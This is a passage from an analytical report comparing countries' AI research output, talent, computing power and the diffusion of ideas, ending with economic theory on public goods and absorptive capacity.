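| All AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 41 |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | not given | 61 |
| 100 most-cited papers, 2024 | 41 | 46 | 4 | 112 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 35 | 59 | not listed | 169 |

India publishes slightly more papers than the United States but has only four of the 100 most-cited. The United States does better as the measure becomes more selective. This could mean American research is better on average, but the way Stanford HAI builds each measure also affects the result.

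### Papers and citations

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. It used software to identify them in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work. The count covers only English-language computer science, so it excludes papers in Chinese. It also excludes research that companies don't publish.

OpenAlex also lacks a country for 39% of the 2024 papers. Leaving these papers out raises China's share to about 29% and the American share to 12%. The share of papers without a country jumped in 2024, so missing data probably explains part of the three-point fall in the American share that Stanford HAI reports for that year.

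China's count among the 100 most-cited papers rose from 33 for 2021 to 41 for 2024, while the American count fell from 64 to 46. Counts this small can change a lot in a year, as when Australia's rose from 2 to 14 between 2023 and 2024. A paper counts once for every country involved, so the ten leading places have a total of 155 credits for 100 papers. Hong Kong's 15 are counted separately from China's 41, though some are probably the same papers.

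For this list, Stanford HAI assigns each organisation to the country of its headquarters. That rule would count the 2015 paper on residual connections as American, although four Chinese researchers wrote it at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. The rule is reasonable for judging who owns research, but it misidentifies where people are able to do it. Cit­ations are also an imperfect guide to foundational ideas, because a survey article or a dataset can be cited more often than a new training method.

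### Notable models

Stanford HAI has published two sets of model counts for 2025, both based on a database that the research group Epoch AI keeps updating. The first version of the chapter used a copy from 12 February 2026 and lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models. The revised report used a copy from 22 April and lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models. Between those dates, the worldwide total rose from 95 to 102, and South Korea's count rose from 5 to 8. The American count rose by nine but the total by only seven, so Epoch AI probably also assigned countries to some models it had already listed. The later figures are better to use, though they may change again.

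Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 and that the American count had also grown, whereas Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region. The Next Web apparently took its 2024 figures from the previous year's report, before Epoch AI had added more models from that year. But even the fall is now doubtful, because the revised report's chart of how developers release their models shows 102 models for 2025 and 98 for 2024, although the text beside the country figures still describes a decline.

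Epoch AI's staff choose notable models by hand, based on criteria such as a new record, historical importance or many citations. A model counts for every country where an author's institution is based. Europe had only two notable models in 2025, one French and one British. Google had 14. Its DeepMind division is based in London, but the work of its British researchers seems to count mostly as American.

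The measure also counts models rather than the ideas in them. For 2025, it includes 20 notable models from OpenAI, five from xAI and four from DeepSeek. Yet many other developers adopted DeepSeek's training method that year, and its architecture influenced later models. A country could therefore produce few notable models and still supply widely used methods.

### Publications since 2000

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) tracks each country's share of the world's AI papers over a longer period.

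| Share of AI papers (%) | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9 | 18.3 | 28.7 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 35.9 |
| United States | 27.6 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| European Union | 29.5 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 12.4 |
| India | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Japan | 8.9 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Canada | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

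These shares split the credit for each paper by author, so a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France counts as four sixths for the United States and one sixth for each of the others. Stanford HAI would give each country full credit. Hung's figures also cover only papers with a known institution, about half of the total, which is probably the main reason China's share is so much higher than in Stanford HAI's count. The 2025 figures are provisional.

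China overtook the United States around 2006, lost ground between 2010 and 2016, and then grew quickly again. Hung measures concentration by squaring the percentage shares of papers from 12 countries and blocs and adding up the results. The score would be 833 if all 12 had equal shares and 10,000 if one country had all the papers. It rose from 1,561 in 2015 to 2,278 in 2025, mostly because of China.

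Canada had just over 2% of the world's AI papers in both 2010 and 2015, while China had between eight and 14 times as many. Between those years, researchers in Toronto built AlexNet, and a group centred on Montreal introduced attention for translation. This is a single case chosen with hindsight, but it shows that a country can produce foundational ideas without publishing much.

Hung also finds that China does better on citations than on volume. Among the 12 countries and blocs, China had about 38% of all papers in 2025 and 48% of the high-impact ones, meaning those whose citations per year put them in the top quarter of the field. The American shares were roughly 15% and 13%. The United States still leads narrowly in Stanford HAI's top 100, but that group includes only about one paper in 2,600, and the headquarters rule favours American companies.

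China's papers averaged about 38 citations in 2025, compared with 15 for American ones. These appear to be averages for papers published that year, and if so, 38 is suspiciously high. Hung warns that citation averages also depend on the size of a country's research community and its citing habits, so they can't establish quality.

Citation habits can greatly affect how often a country's papers are cited. Suppose two countries each publish 100 equally good papers, and every paper cites ten others. Researchers in the first country cite only papers from their own country, while those in the second divide their citations evenly between the two countries. The first country then receives 1,500 citations, or 15 per paper, and the second receives 500, or five per paper.

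### Researchers

The net flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI describes this as a fall in the number of people moving there, but its chart shows arrivals minus departures, so the fall could come from more departures as well as fewer arrivals. For example, if 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave one year, and 900 arrive and 870 leave the next, the net flow falls by 90%, from 300 to 30, although arrivals fall by only 10%.

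The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks people through their papers, datasets, models and public career records. The American net inflow fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages, which would mean a net gain of about 310 people in 2025. Zeki assumes people haven't moved until they update their career profiles, which many do late, so its data probably exaggerate the latest fall.

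A fall in student arrivals is further evidence that the country's appeal is declining. *Beyond Ethics* (2025) reports that 19% fewer international students arrived in August 2025 than a year earlier, with arrivals down 44% from India and 12% from China. These figures cover students of every subject, most of whom will never work on AI. But if the decline lasts, it could matter a good deal to a country where immigrants made up most of the team that invented the Transformer.

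Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in India or Germany, the next two countries in its data. Switzerland and Singapore have the most relative to population, with about 110 per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. Zeki lists five times as many people in Canada as in Japan, although Japan publishes nearly twice as many AI papers by Hung's count, so its data probably omit many researchers in Asia. The data don't cover China, so they are of little use for comparing the two leading countries.

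*Beyond Ethics* also reports that 47% of top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and 18% in the United States. It presents this as current, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces the 47% to 2022 data from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. MacroPolo looked at researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that more of them worked in the United States (42%) than in China (28%).

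A 2025 study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. The same year, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time in the United States. DeepSeek could therefore staff a leading laboratory largely with people trained in China. In this respect, the United States now seems to depend more on Chinese education than DeepSeek does on American education.

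Leadership of joint projects is moving towards China more slowly. *China's rising leadership in global science* (Wu, Esposito and Evans, 2025) used a machine-learning model to identify the leaders of almost six million international research teams across all of science. Scientists in China held about 45% of leading roles in US–China teams in 2023, up from 30% in 2010. If the trend continues, the two countries will have equal numbers of leaders in 2027 or 2028. But China also supplies many of the other team members. After adjusting for this, the study does not expect a Chinese team member to be as likely to lead as an American one until after 2087. The pattern also holds for AI. Project leaders usually have a large say in the questions and methods, so their numbers are a closer measure of original work than the number of papers.

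### Companies and universities

Companies produced 93 of the 102 notable models of 2025, or 91%. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 45. Universities produced two on their own and another five with companies. Since 2014, the most productive universities, Tsinghua and Stanford, have produced 26 notable models each, while Google has produced 193.

Chesterman and Loy argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the centre of AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers. They cite the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two DeepMind researchers for predicting protein structures. They also warn that universities struggle to examine or reproduce the systems their own research increasingly relies on. According to Stanford HAI, developers published open-source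 training code for only four of the 102 models, which supports this warning.

The move from universities to companies is clearer for finished models than for ideas. Academic institutions still produced 68% of AI papers in 2024, and companies 11%. Companies working without academic partners produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022, but only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. They may have had less to publish, but more likely they are publishing less of what they know. Universities also still develop methods that companies adopt, such as Stanford's direct preference optimisation.

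The movement of researchers to companies may still weaken university research. Hung cites studies by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that highly cited deep learning specialists were especially likely to leave for companies, and that their published work then became less novel and less influential. This could be because companies direct them towards products or keep their best work secret. However, the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that the additional graduates went into academic jobs.

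### Computing power

The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and by the end of 2025 it had the computing power of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia designed the chips that provide more than 60% of this capacity, and Google and Amazon designed most of the rest. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips, so even the United States depends on another country for the chips it uses in AI research.

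These figures show who designs and makes the chips, but not who can use them. Stanford HAI also counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China. The count doesn't account for their size, and a small office facility is no use for training a leading model. China ranks below Germany and Britain, which is a good reason not to treat the count as a ranking of computing power for AI.

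*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers about 500 large systems. The United States had about 75% of their total computing performance and China 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset includes only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide theirs, so China's true share could be higher. The gap between the two countries is still far wider in computing power than in papers or notable models.

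American investors are likely to keep the gap wide for some time. Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out large government funds. DeepSeek's success with reasoning models shows that a laboratory with less hardware can still contribute important methods. But testing an idea at full scale takes computing power, and developers with more computing power can test more ideas at once.

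### AI systems that produce theory

Companies with the strongest models can now also use them for theoretical research. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation.

The hypothesis concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n statements that can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Faster methods existed, but most researchers believed that the time needed in the worst cases must still grow exponentially with n.

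The number of steps the new algorithms take is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, the number of statements. If, for illustration, that power were the square root of n, going from 100 statements to 400 would raise it from 10 to 20. With a method that tries every combination, the power would rise from 100 to 400. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

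OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a proof that a computer had checked line by line, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Two American companies reached the same major result at nearly the same time. This suggests that their models' capability mattered more than one laboratory's insight, though a single result is limited evidence.

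Researchers without access to the companies' internal models can still use what the companies publish. Anyone can check the proof, teach it and build on it, and the simpler versions show that outsiders can improve on it quickly. But these researchers can't use an equally strong system on their own questions. The companies can choose which open problems to try first, and they learn the results before anyone else. A university in Nairobi or Warsaw can wait for the public version of a model, but by then the companies may already have tried the problems its researchers care about.

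The disadvantage is likely to be greater for AI methods than for mathematics. A proof is complete once someone publishes it, and checking it takes little computing power. A new training method has to work on large models, which few universities can train, and its inventors have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Other countries could learn about the Transformer from a published paper. If companies' internal models begin to find better architectures or training methods, those countries may see only the improved products and might have to rediscover the methods themselves.

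Chesterman and Loy recommend that universities stop competing at the technological frontier and concentrate on judging and preserving reliable knowledge. They add that cheap AI tools can give poorly funded researchers help with programming and statistics that only rich laboratories used to have, although these tools often work best in English and depend on foreign companies. Their advice not to compete is sensible for training the largest models, which most universities can't afford, but it seems too cautious for theory. The researchers who simplified the 3-SAT proof contributed to the frontier within days, and a country needs people with such expertise even to understand the results from the companies' systems.

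## How research clusters shape which ideas spread

Most of the influential AI papers come from the United States and China. For a published idea to spread, other researchers have to notice it and have the data and hardware to test it. Research clusters, the places and tight networks where many people work on the same subject, can help with both. It is hard to tell how many good ideas fail for lack of such help, because an idea that nobody takes up leaves little trace.

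### Hiring and prestige

New professors often bring the topics they studied as doctoral students to the universities that hire them. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters, using the careers of 5,032 professors at the 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. For five topics, they checked whether the first person to publish on the topic in each department was a new arrival who already worked on it or someone who was there before.

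Departments took up one of the topics 241 times. In 88 of those cases (37%), a new professor brought the topic, and 81% of these professors had moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. The 81% does little to show that prestige has an influence, because nearly all academic hiring goes in that direction. Only 12% of the professors in the data worked at a more prestigious department than the one that trained them.

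Morgan and colleagues also shuffled paper titles at random to see how often new hires would appear to bring in a topic by chance. For four of the five topics, hiring accounted for clearly more adoptions than chance would. In quantum computing, for example, it accounted for 32% of adoptions, compared with 22% by chance. Deep learning was the exception, at 35% compared with 34%. It may have been so popular that professors took it up without a new colleague introducing it.

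The evidence that prestige itself helps ideas spread comes from a simulation. In it, an idea starts in one department and passes along each hiring link with a fixed probability, which represents the idea's quality. Ideas spread further when they start in prestigious departments, especially if they are mediocre, while very good ideas usually spread widely wherever they start. But Morgan and colleagues define prestige by how well a department places its graduates, and the simulated ideas travel mainly along those placements, so ideas from prestigious departments were almost bound to spread further.

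### Citations between countries

Researchers in two countries who write about similar things would normally cite each other often. Comparing citations with the wording of abstracts can therefore show which countries are cited more than their subjects alone would predict. In nearly 20 million papers from about 150 fields, published between 1980 and 2012, the United States was cited far more than this. Citations also matched wording less closely outside the leading scientific countries. Among the leading countries in 2012, citations one standard deviation higher went with wording that was 0.31 standard deviations more similar. Across all countries, the figure was only 0.23.

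Some American papers may deserve their extra citations, since papers with similar wording can differ in quality. The data also stop in the year AlexNet appeared. Still, a country's position can change fairly quickly. China received fewer citations than expected for its subjects in the 1980s and more than expected in the 2000s.

In *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas*, Gates, Gao and Mane (2024) argue that scientific recognition is splitting along regional and cultural lines, and that the usual picture of a Western centre and a dependent periphery leaves this out. If they are right, an idea may become standard in one region while researchers elsewhere hardly know it, and a small country has to follow several centres to keep up.

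### Shared benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of data on which researchers compare their methods. Papers that beat the best previous score are easier to publish, so researchers tend to develop methods that do well on existing benchmarks. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined 43,140 uses of datasets in machine-learning papers. More than half involved datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western.

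Many researchers also borrow datasets made for other purposes. Only about 7% of the papers on image generation used data collected for that task. Four of the eight most popular face-recognition datasets had only corporate, US military or Chinese government funding, and Microsoft withdrew one of them after a privacy dispute.

Koch and colleagues regard some concentration as healthy, because a shared test lets people agree on whether a method works. It also saves newcomers the expense of collecting data. DeepSeek tested its GRPO training method on MATH, a set of problems from American researchers, so anyone could compare the result with earlier ones. The twelve-institution figure shows who makes the popular tests. Koch's team suspected that these institutions also steer which questions the field studies, but did not try to measure that.

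### The hardware lottery

An idea is also more likely to spread if it runs well on chips that people already own. Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even though another idea may be just as good.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large multiplications involved. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be much better. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

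Success with one kind of chip can then make it harder to try something different. Capsule networks, proposed in 2017, were meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that companies had optimised for standard networks. Geoffrey Hinton was one of their inventors, but even his fame did not make up for the poor match with the hardware.

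Hooker's essay does not measure the effect, and she acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks might have failed anyway. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to the Transformer and warns that specialised chips could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a method that drafts a whole passage and then refines it. It also says that the lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on what already works.

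Text diffusion now looks like a weak example. In February 2025, researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group published LLaDA, a text-diffusion model built on a Transformer that runs on ordinary graphics chips. Linear attention returned after researchers found ways to compute it efficiently on modern hardware. A poor fit with the available chips can delay an idea for decades, but people who understand both the idea and the chips can sometimes fix the mismatch.

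### The narrowing of attention since 2017

Prestige, benchmarks and hardware could all push researchers towards the same few ideas. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that this is happening and that it will make the next breakthrough harder to find. They analysed 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025.

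For each paper they picked out the ten most distinctive words, then measured how unevenly each year's papers used them. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every item has an equal share and approaches 1 when one item has nearly everything. It is the sum of the differences between every pair of items, divided by the number of items times their total. If four topics have 10, 19, 30 and 41 papers, the six differences add up to 104, and the coefficient is 104 / (4 × 100) = 0.26.

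The coefficient for computer science was about 0.26 until 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, and rose to 0.33 within eight years. In the example, 0.33 would correspond to 6, 18, 30 and 46 papers. The change is noticeable, but plenty of work is still outside the largest topic.

Lu and colleagues also divided computer science into AI, systems and theory, and found 918,862 occasions since 1990 when a researcher's main field changed. About 54% of these moves were into AI and at most 46% were out of it, so AI gained at least 70,000 more than it lost. But a researcher who works between two fields may have been counted several times. The 54% also covers the whole period, so it can't show whether the Transformer made such moves more common.

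Lu's team describes the typical mover as mid-career, but in their statistical model the peak comes 31.8 years after a researcher's first paper, which is late in most careers.

Lu and colleagues tracked ideas by treating every noun in a title or abstract as one idea. A noun counts as established if it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer, then fell each time. The number of active ideas also dropped below its expected level late in each cycle, slightly in the AlexNet cycle and severely in the Transformer cycle. Its curve has begun to bend downwards again in the period since 2022. They found a similar pattern in structural biology after advances such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

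Counting new nouns is a crude way to measure new ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words long before 2017, so this method would probably miss the central ideas of the Transformer paper but count the name of a new product. Using phrases instead of single nouns gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. But the share of nouns that are new will also tend to fall as the list of known nouns grows.

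The evidence for "exhaustion" is weaker still. The expected number of active ideas comes from a curve with six adjustable values, fitted separately to each cycle. The AlexNet cycle ran only from 2012 to 2017, which gives about six yearly observations, and a curve this flexible can match almost any six points. The period since 2022 is even shorter, and Lu's team says it has too little data for a definite conclusion.

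Other researchers find that attention has narrowed, but they disagree about when the narrowing began. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted about 494,000 AI papers into 150 topics. Inequality between the topics fell until around 2012 and then rose, which would suggest that the turning point was AlexNet rather than the Transformer. Koch and colleagues found that dataset use within individual tasks became more concentrated between 2015 and 2020, but less so in language processing, where the Transformer first took over. These studies measure different things, so they don't rule out a break in 2017, but they make it harder to attribute the narrowing to the Transformer alone.

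The warning about peer review depends on a simulation. Several conferences now ask people who submit more papers to review more. In a simulated field of 100 scientists, five submit about ten times as many papers as each of the others. Asking those five to review more gives them more influence, and the accepted papers drift towards their tastes. But the simulated reviewers penalise a paper more than seven times as heavily for its distance from their own taste as for its distance from its author's expertise, which represents lower quality. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of what could happen, and it can't show how large the effect is at real conferences.

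Convergence can also be efficient. Because so many developers use the Transformer, an improvement from Shenzhen or Edinburgh can go straight into an American model. A smaller share for other approaches doesn't necessarily mean less work on them. If a field grows from 100 papers to 200 while the share outside the dominant approach falls from 60% to 45%, the number of papers on alternatives still rises from 60 to 90. Lu and colleagues reply that what matters is how much variety remains when the dominant approach stops producing advances. Their concern is reasonable, but their data support the claim that research is narrowing much better than the claim that this narrowing will lead to fewer breakthroughs.

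### How countries move between topics

A country's existing strengths affect which ideas it can take up next. Zhou and colleagues call a country specialised in a topic if the topic makes up a larger share of its AI papers than of the world's. A country with 6% of its AI papers on robotics, compared with 3% worldwide, would count as specialised in robotics. Between 1990 and 2021, the United States specialised in a wide range of topics, especially language and robotics. China specialised in computer vision and older statistical methods, Japan in robotics, and France in mathematical topics.

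Zhou's team then made a map in which two topics are close if the same people tend to write about both. From one decade to the next, countries were more likely to become specialised in topics close to their existing strengths. Papers that closely fitted those strengths were also about four times as likely to be among the 5% most cited as papers that fitted them poorly.

Residual connections fit this pattern. China already specialised in computer vision in the 2000s, and the Beijing team developed residual connections for image recognition before the Transformer used them for language. A country can therefore contribute to a foundational idea through its strength in a neighbouring field.

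The map makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is because it covers the whole period at once, and so seems to include the later papers whose topics it helps to predict. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT and reasoning models. Closeness to existing strengths explains only a little of the variation in citations. A government could reasonably use such a map to find promising topics, but it would be a mistake to refuse money to a good group because its subject is far from the country's strengths.

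The concentration of research matters more when other researchers build on the results. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) studied 692 papers on bias in AI systems. First authors in the United States wrote 48.7% of all the papers but 58.3% of those on general methods, which supply definitions and tests for work on medicine or language models. China's share was 17.2% of the papers on language models and only 1.3% of those on general methods.

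Work on the general methods was less concentrated among institutions than work on smaller subjects such as recommendation systems, where a few groups did much of the research. The American share may also be somewhat overstated because Shrestha and colleagues added the proceedings of one fairness conference to their database searches. They worry that a definition of fairness developed in one culture may fail in another. Eye contact, for example, often suggests confidence in Western countries but can seem disrespectful in Japan, so a system that scores job interviews could pass an American test and still treat Japanese candidates unfairly. Their data show who writes the general papers but not how often the methods fail elsewhere.

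### How ideas travel through open weights

Open weights let researchers use another country's work without hiring anyone or waiting for a paper to become well known. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest model family on Hugging Face. Many derivatives are only compressed copies or small adjustments, so the total measures Qwen's popularity better than it measures the amount of new research.

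American researchers have used Qwen in well-known work on reasoning. The Berkeley team that reproduced R1's behaviour for about $30 started from a small Qwen model. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 reasoning examples to create s1, a model they could make reason for longer. Nvidia's ProRL experiment on long training runs started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

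Students learn on Qwen as well. A 2025 assignment in Stanford's course on building language models from scratch required students to use reinforcement learning to make a small Qwen model better at mathematics. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher based in the US, also uses a small Qwen model in his textbook on building reasoning models. Students who learn on one family of models will probably use it for their first experiments, much as earlier students learned on American software.

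Ideas have also travelled the other way. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Qwen and Meta's Llama. Only these smaller models were built on Qwen and Llama, although Luong lists R1 itself as built on them.

A researcher who downloads a model gets its architecture and abilities, but usually not the data or full method used to train it. This affects research as well as independence, because a result tested only on Qwen may reflect something Alibaba did in training, as the experiment with random rewards suggested. An American group that uses Qwen for convenience could switch to another model fairly easily, but its method might then stop working.

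### AI research agents

Researchers increasingly ask AI agents for ideas, which could make the search for new methods either broader or more uniform. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave agents sets of five related papers and asked for new ideas. The researchers combined five ways of organising an agent with five language models and collected 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields, including computer science.

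They turned each idea and paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured its distance from the average of the five starting papers. On this measure, 0 would mean no difference in meaning from that average. The average distance was 0.322 for the agents' ideas and 0.410 for later human-written papers that cited at least one of the starting papers. The agents' ideas were also more similar to each other than the human papers were. About 90% of the agents' ideas included a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% asked a new research question.

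Part of the gap in distance may come from an uneven comparison, because the agents had to base their ideas on all five papers, while a human author could cite one of them in passing and write about something else. The distance also depended on how the agents were organised. Models that only answered a prompt averaged 0.265, while a group of agents that discussed their proposals reached 0.382, much closer to the human figure.

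Four of the five models were small and had open weights, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, is no longer among the strongest. GPT-5.4 stayed closer to the starting papers than the average agent, but its ideas fell in areas where papers were cited about as often as the human follow-up work. More capable systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, so AI can find important new methods. But they were answering a famous existing question, and Tang and Yang found that agents are much better at proposing methods than questions. If laboratories rely on the same few models to choose their questions, they could end up working on similar things even when they are far apart.

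### Researchers leaving the large laboratories

Some well-known researchers have left large companies to look for alternatives. Llion Jones, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, helped found Sakana AI in Tokyo. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started AMI Labs in Paris, which develops models that learn how the physical world changes. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, where he is working on systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text.

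These companies widen the search somewhat, but they depart from the Transformer more in their goals than in their designs. At Meta, LeCun's team used Transformers in models that learned to predict what happens in videos. Silver mainly proposes a different way to train a system, which could work with several architectures. Sakana has changed the architecture more. Its Continuous Thought Machine, published in 2025, uses the timing of activity in its artificial neurons as part of the computation. But its internal steps must run one after another, so training is slow on current chips, the same problem that held back recurrent networks.

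The new companies also spread ambitious research to Tokyo, Paris and London, but their founders were already well known for work at companies such as Google and Bell Laboratories. Investors can't easily judge an untested architecture, so they have good reason to rely on the reputation of the person proposing it. Someone with the same idea but no famous past employer would probably struggle to raise enough money to test it at scale.

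## What economic theory says about relying on other countries' research

Economists have argued since the 1950s about who should pay for research that anyone can use. They mostly had companies in mind, but much of their reasoning also applies to countries. The simplest version suggests that a country can save money by letting others make the discoveries.

### Research as a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that people can share without using it up and that is hard to keep from those who haven't paid. Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that scientific knowledge has similar properties. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow pointed out that passing on information costs very little, so society gets the most from it when everyone can use it for free. But free use leaves the discoverer with nothing to sell,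 so companies will do too little research. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are mainly useful to other researchers.

Patents solve only part of this problem. Suppose a company finds that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might let the company charge people who use the metal. But an inventor who hears of the result and tests chemically similar metals also benefits, and Arrow thought a law that could charge everyone in that position would be impossibly complicated. Selling the information privately is also hard, because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

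The same problem arises between countries. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 3 to each of ten countries. The total benefit would be 30, but a country that paid for the project alone would lose 7. If one country pays anyway, the other nine receive benefits worth 27 for free. Google's publication of the Transformer provided this kind of free benefit to every country with people able to use it.

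A country that relies on other countries' research needs someone else to keep paying for it and publishing the results. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his earlier argument, but he had wrongly assumed that nobody could patent a scientific finding. In several cases, patent holders had decided who could work with a finding and had kept competitors out. The leading AI companies similarly restrict the use of their methods by keeping them secret.

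### The cost of learning from others

Free information is useful only to people who understand it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called the ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge "absorptive capacity", and argued that companies acquire it largely by doing research of their own. In *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989), they described a company's new knowledge, z, roughly as follows:

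z = M + γ(θR + T)

M is what the company learns from its own research. R is its competitors' research, θ is the share of it that leaks out, and T is knowledge from universities and government laboratories. Absorptive capacity, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the company does more research.

For example, suppose outsiders' work offers 100 units of knowledge. A company that produces 2 units of its own might absorb 5% of the outsiders' work, for a total of 7. If it doubles its own output to 4 and can now absorb 10%, the total rises to 14. Two of the seven extra units come from its own research, and the other five come from absorbing more of the outsiders' work. Leaks between competitors may therefore lead companies to do more research, because they have more to learn from each other, whereas Arrow saw leaks only as a reason to do less.

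Cohen and Levinthal (1990) developed the idea further in *Absorptive Capacity*. They cited an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. They also described "lockout", in which a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may not notice an important advance until catching up has become more expensive. A few well-informed people can't prevent this alone, because their colleagues need enough background to understand what they report. Hiring experts helps less than one might expect, since newcomers take time to learn how an organisation works.

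Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on American manufacturers, using data on up to 1,719 business units from the mid-1970s. They reasoned that companies find basic science harder to absorb than applied science, because basic scientists aren't writing with companies' needs in mind, so industries that depend on basic science should do more research. Managers rated the relevance of each science on a seven-point scale. In one of the estimates, each extra point for a basic science was associated with additional research spending equal to 0.19% of sales, while each extra point for an applied science was associated with slightly lower spending. The result shows that companies spend as if learning requires research, but it doesn't directly show that the companies that spent more learned more.

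Nathan Rosenberg's 1990 paper *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, as summarised on AcaWiki, gives further reasons why companies pay for basic research. Large, established companies can wait a long time for a return. Some make basic discoveries by accident while working on practical problems. Others find that the best way to follow a research community is to take part in it. This last reason is the most relevant to AI, where people learn much of the useful information from colleagues before it is published.

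The United States once relied heavily on foreign science. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) write in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* that American universities lagged well behind the best European ones before the Second World War, and that most leading American scientists had trained in Europe. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues argue in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that American companies built their own laboratories partly to make up for this weakness. Manufacturers employed fewer than 3,000 scientists and engineers in 1921 and nearly 46,000 in 1946. The country did well for decades with science from abroad, but it paid many people to understand and use it.

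Absorptive capacity can also help explain why some poor countries catch up with rich ones while others fall further behind, as Aghion and Jaravel discuss in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. The theory gives countries a good reason to do some research in every important field, but a weaker reason to try to be first, because they can maintain absorptive capacity by reproducing and improving other people's work.

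### Krugman's model of North and South

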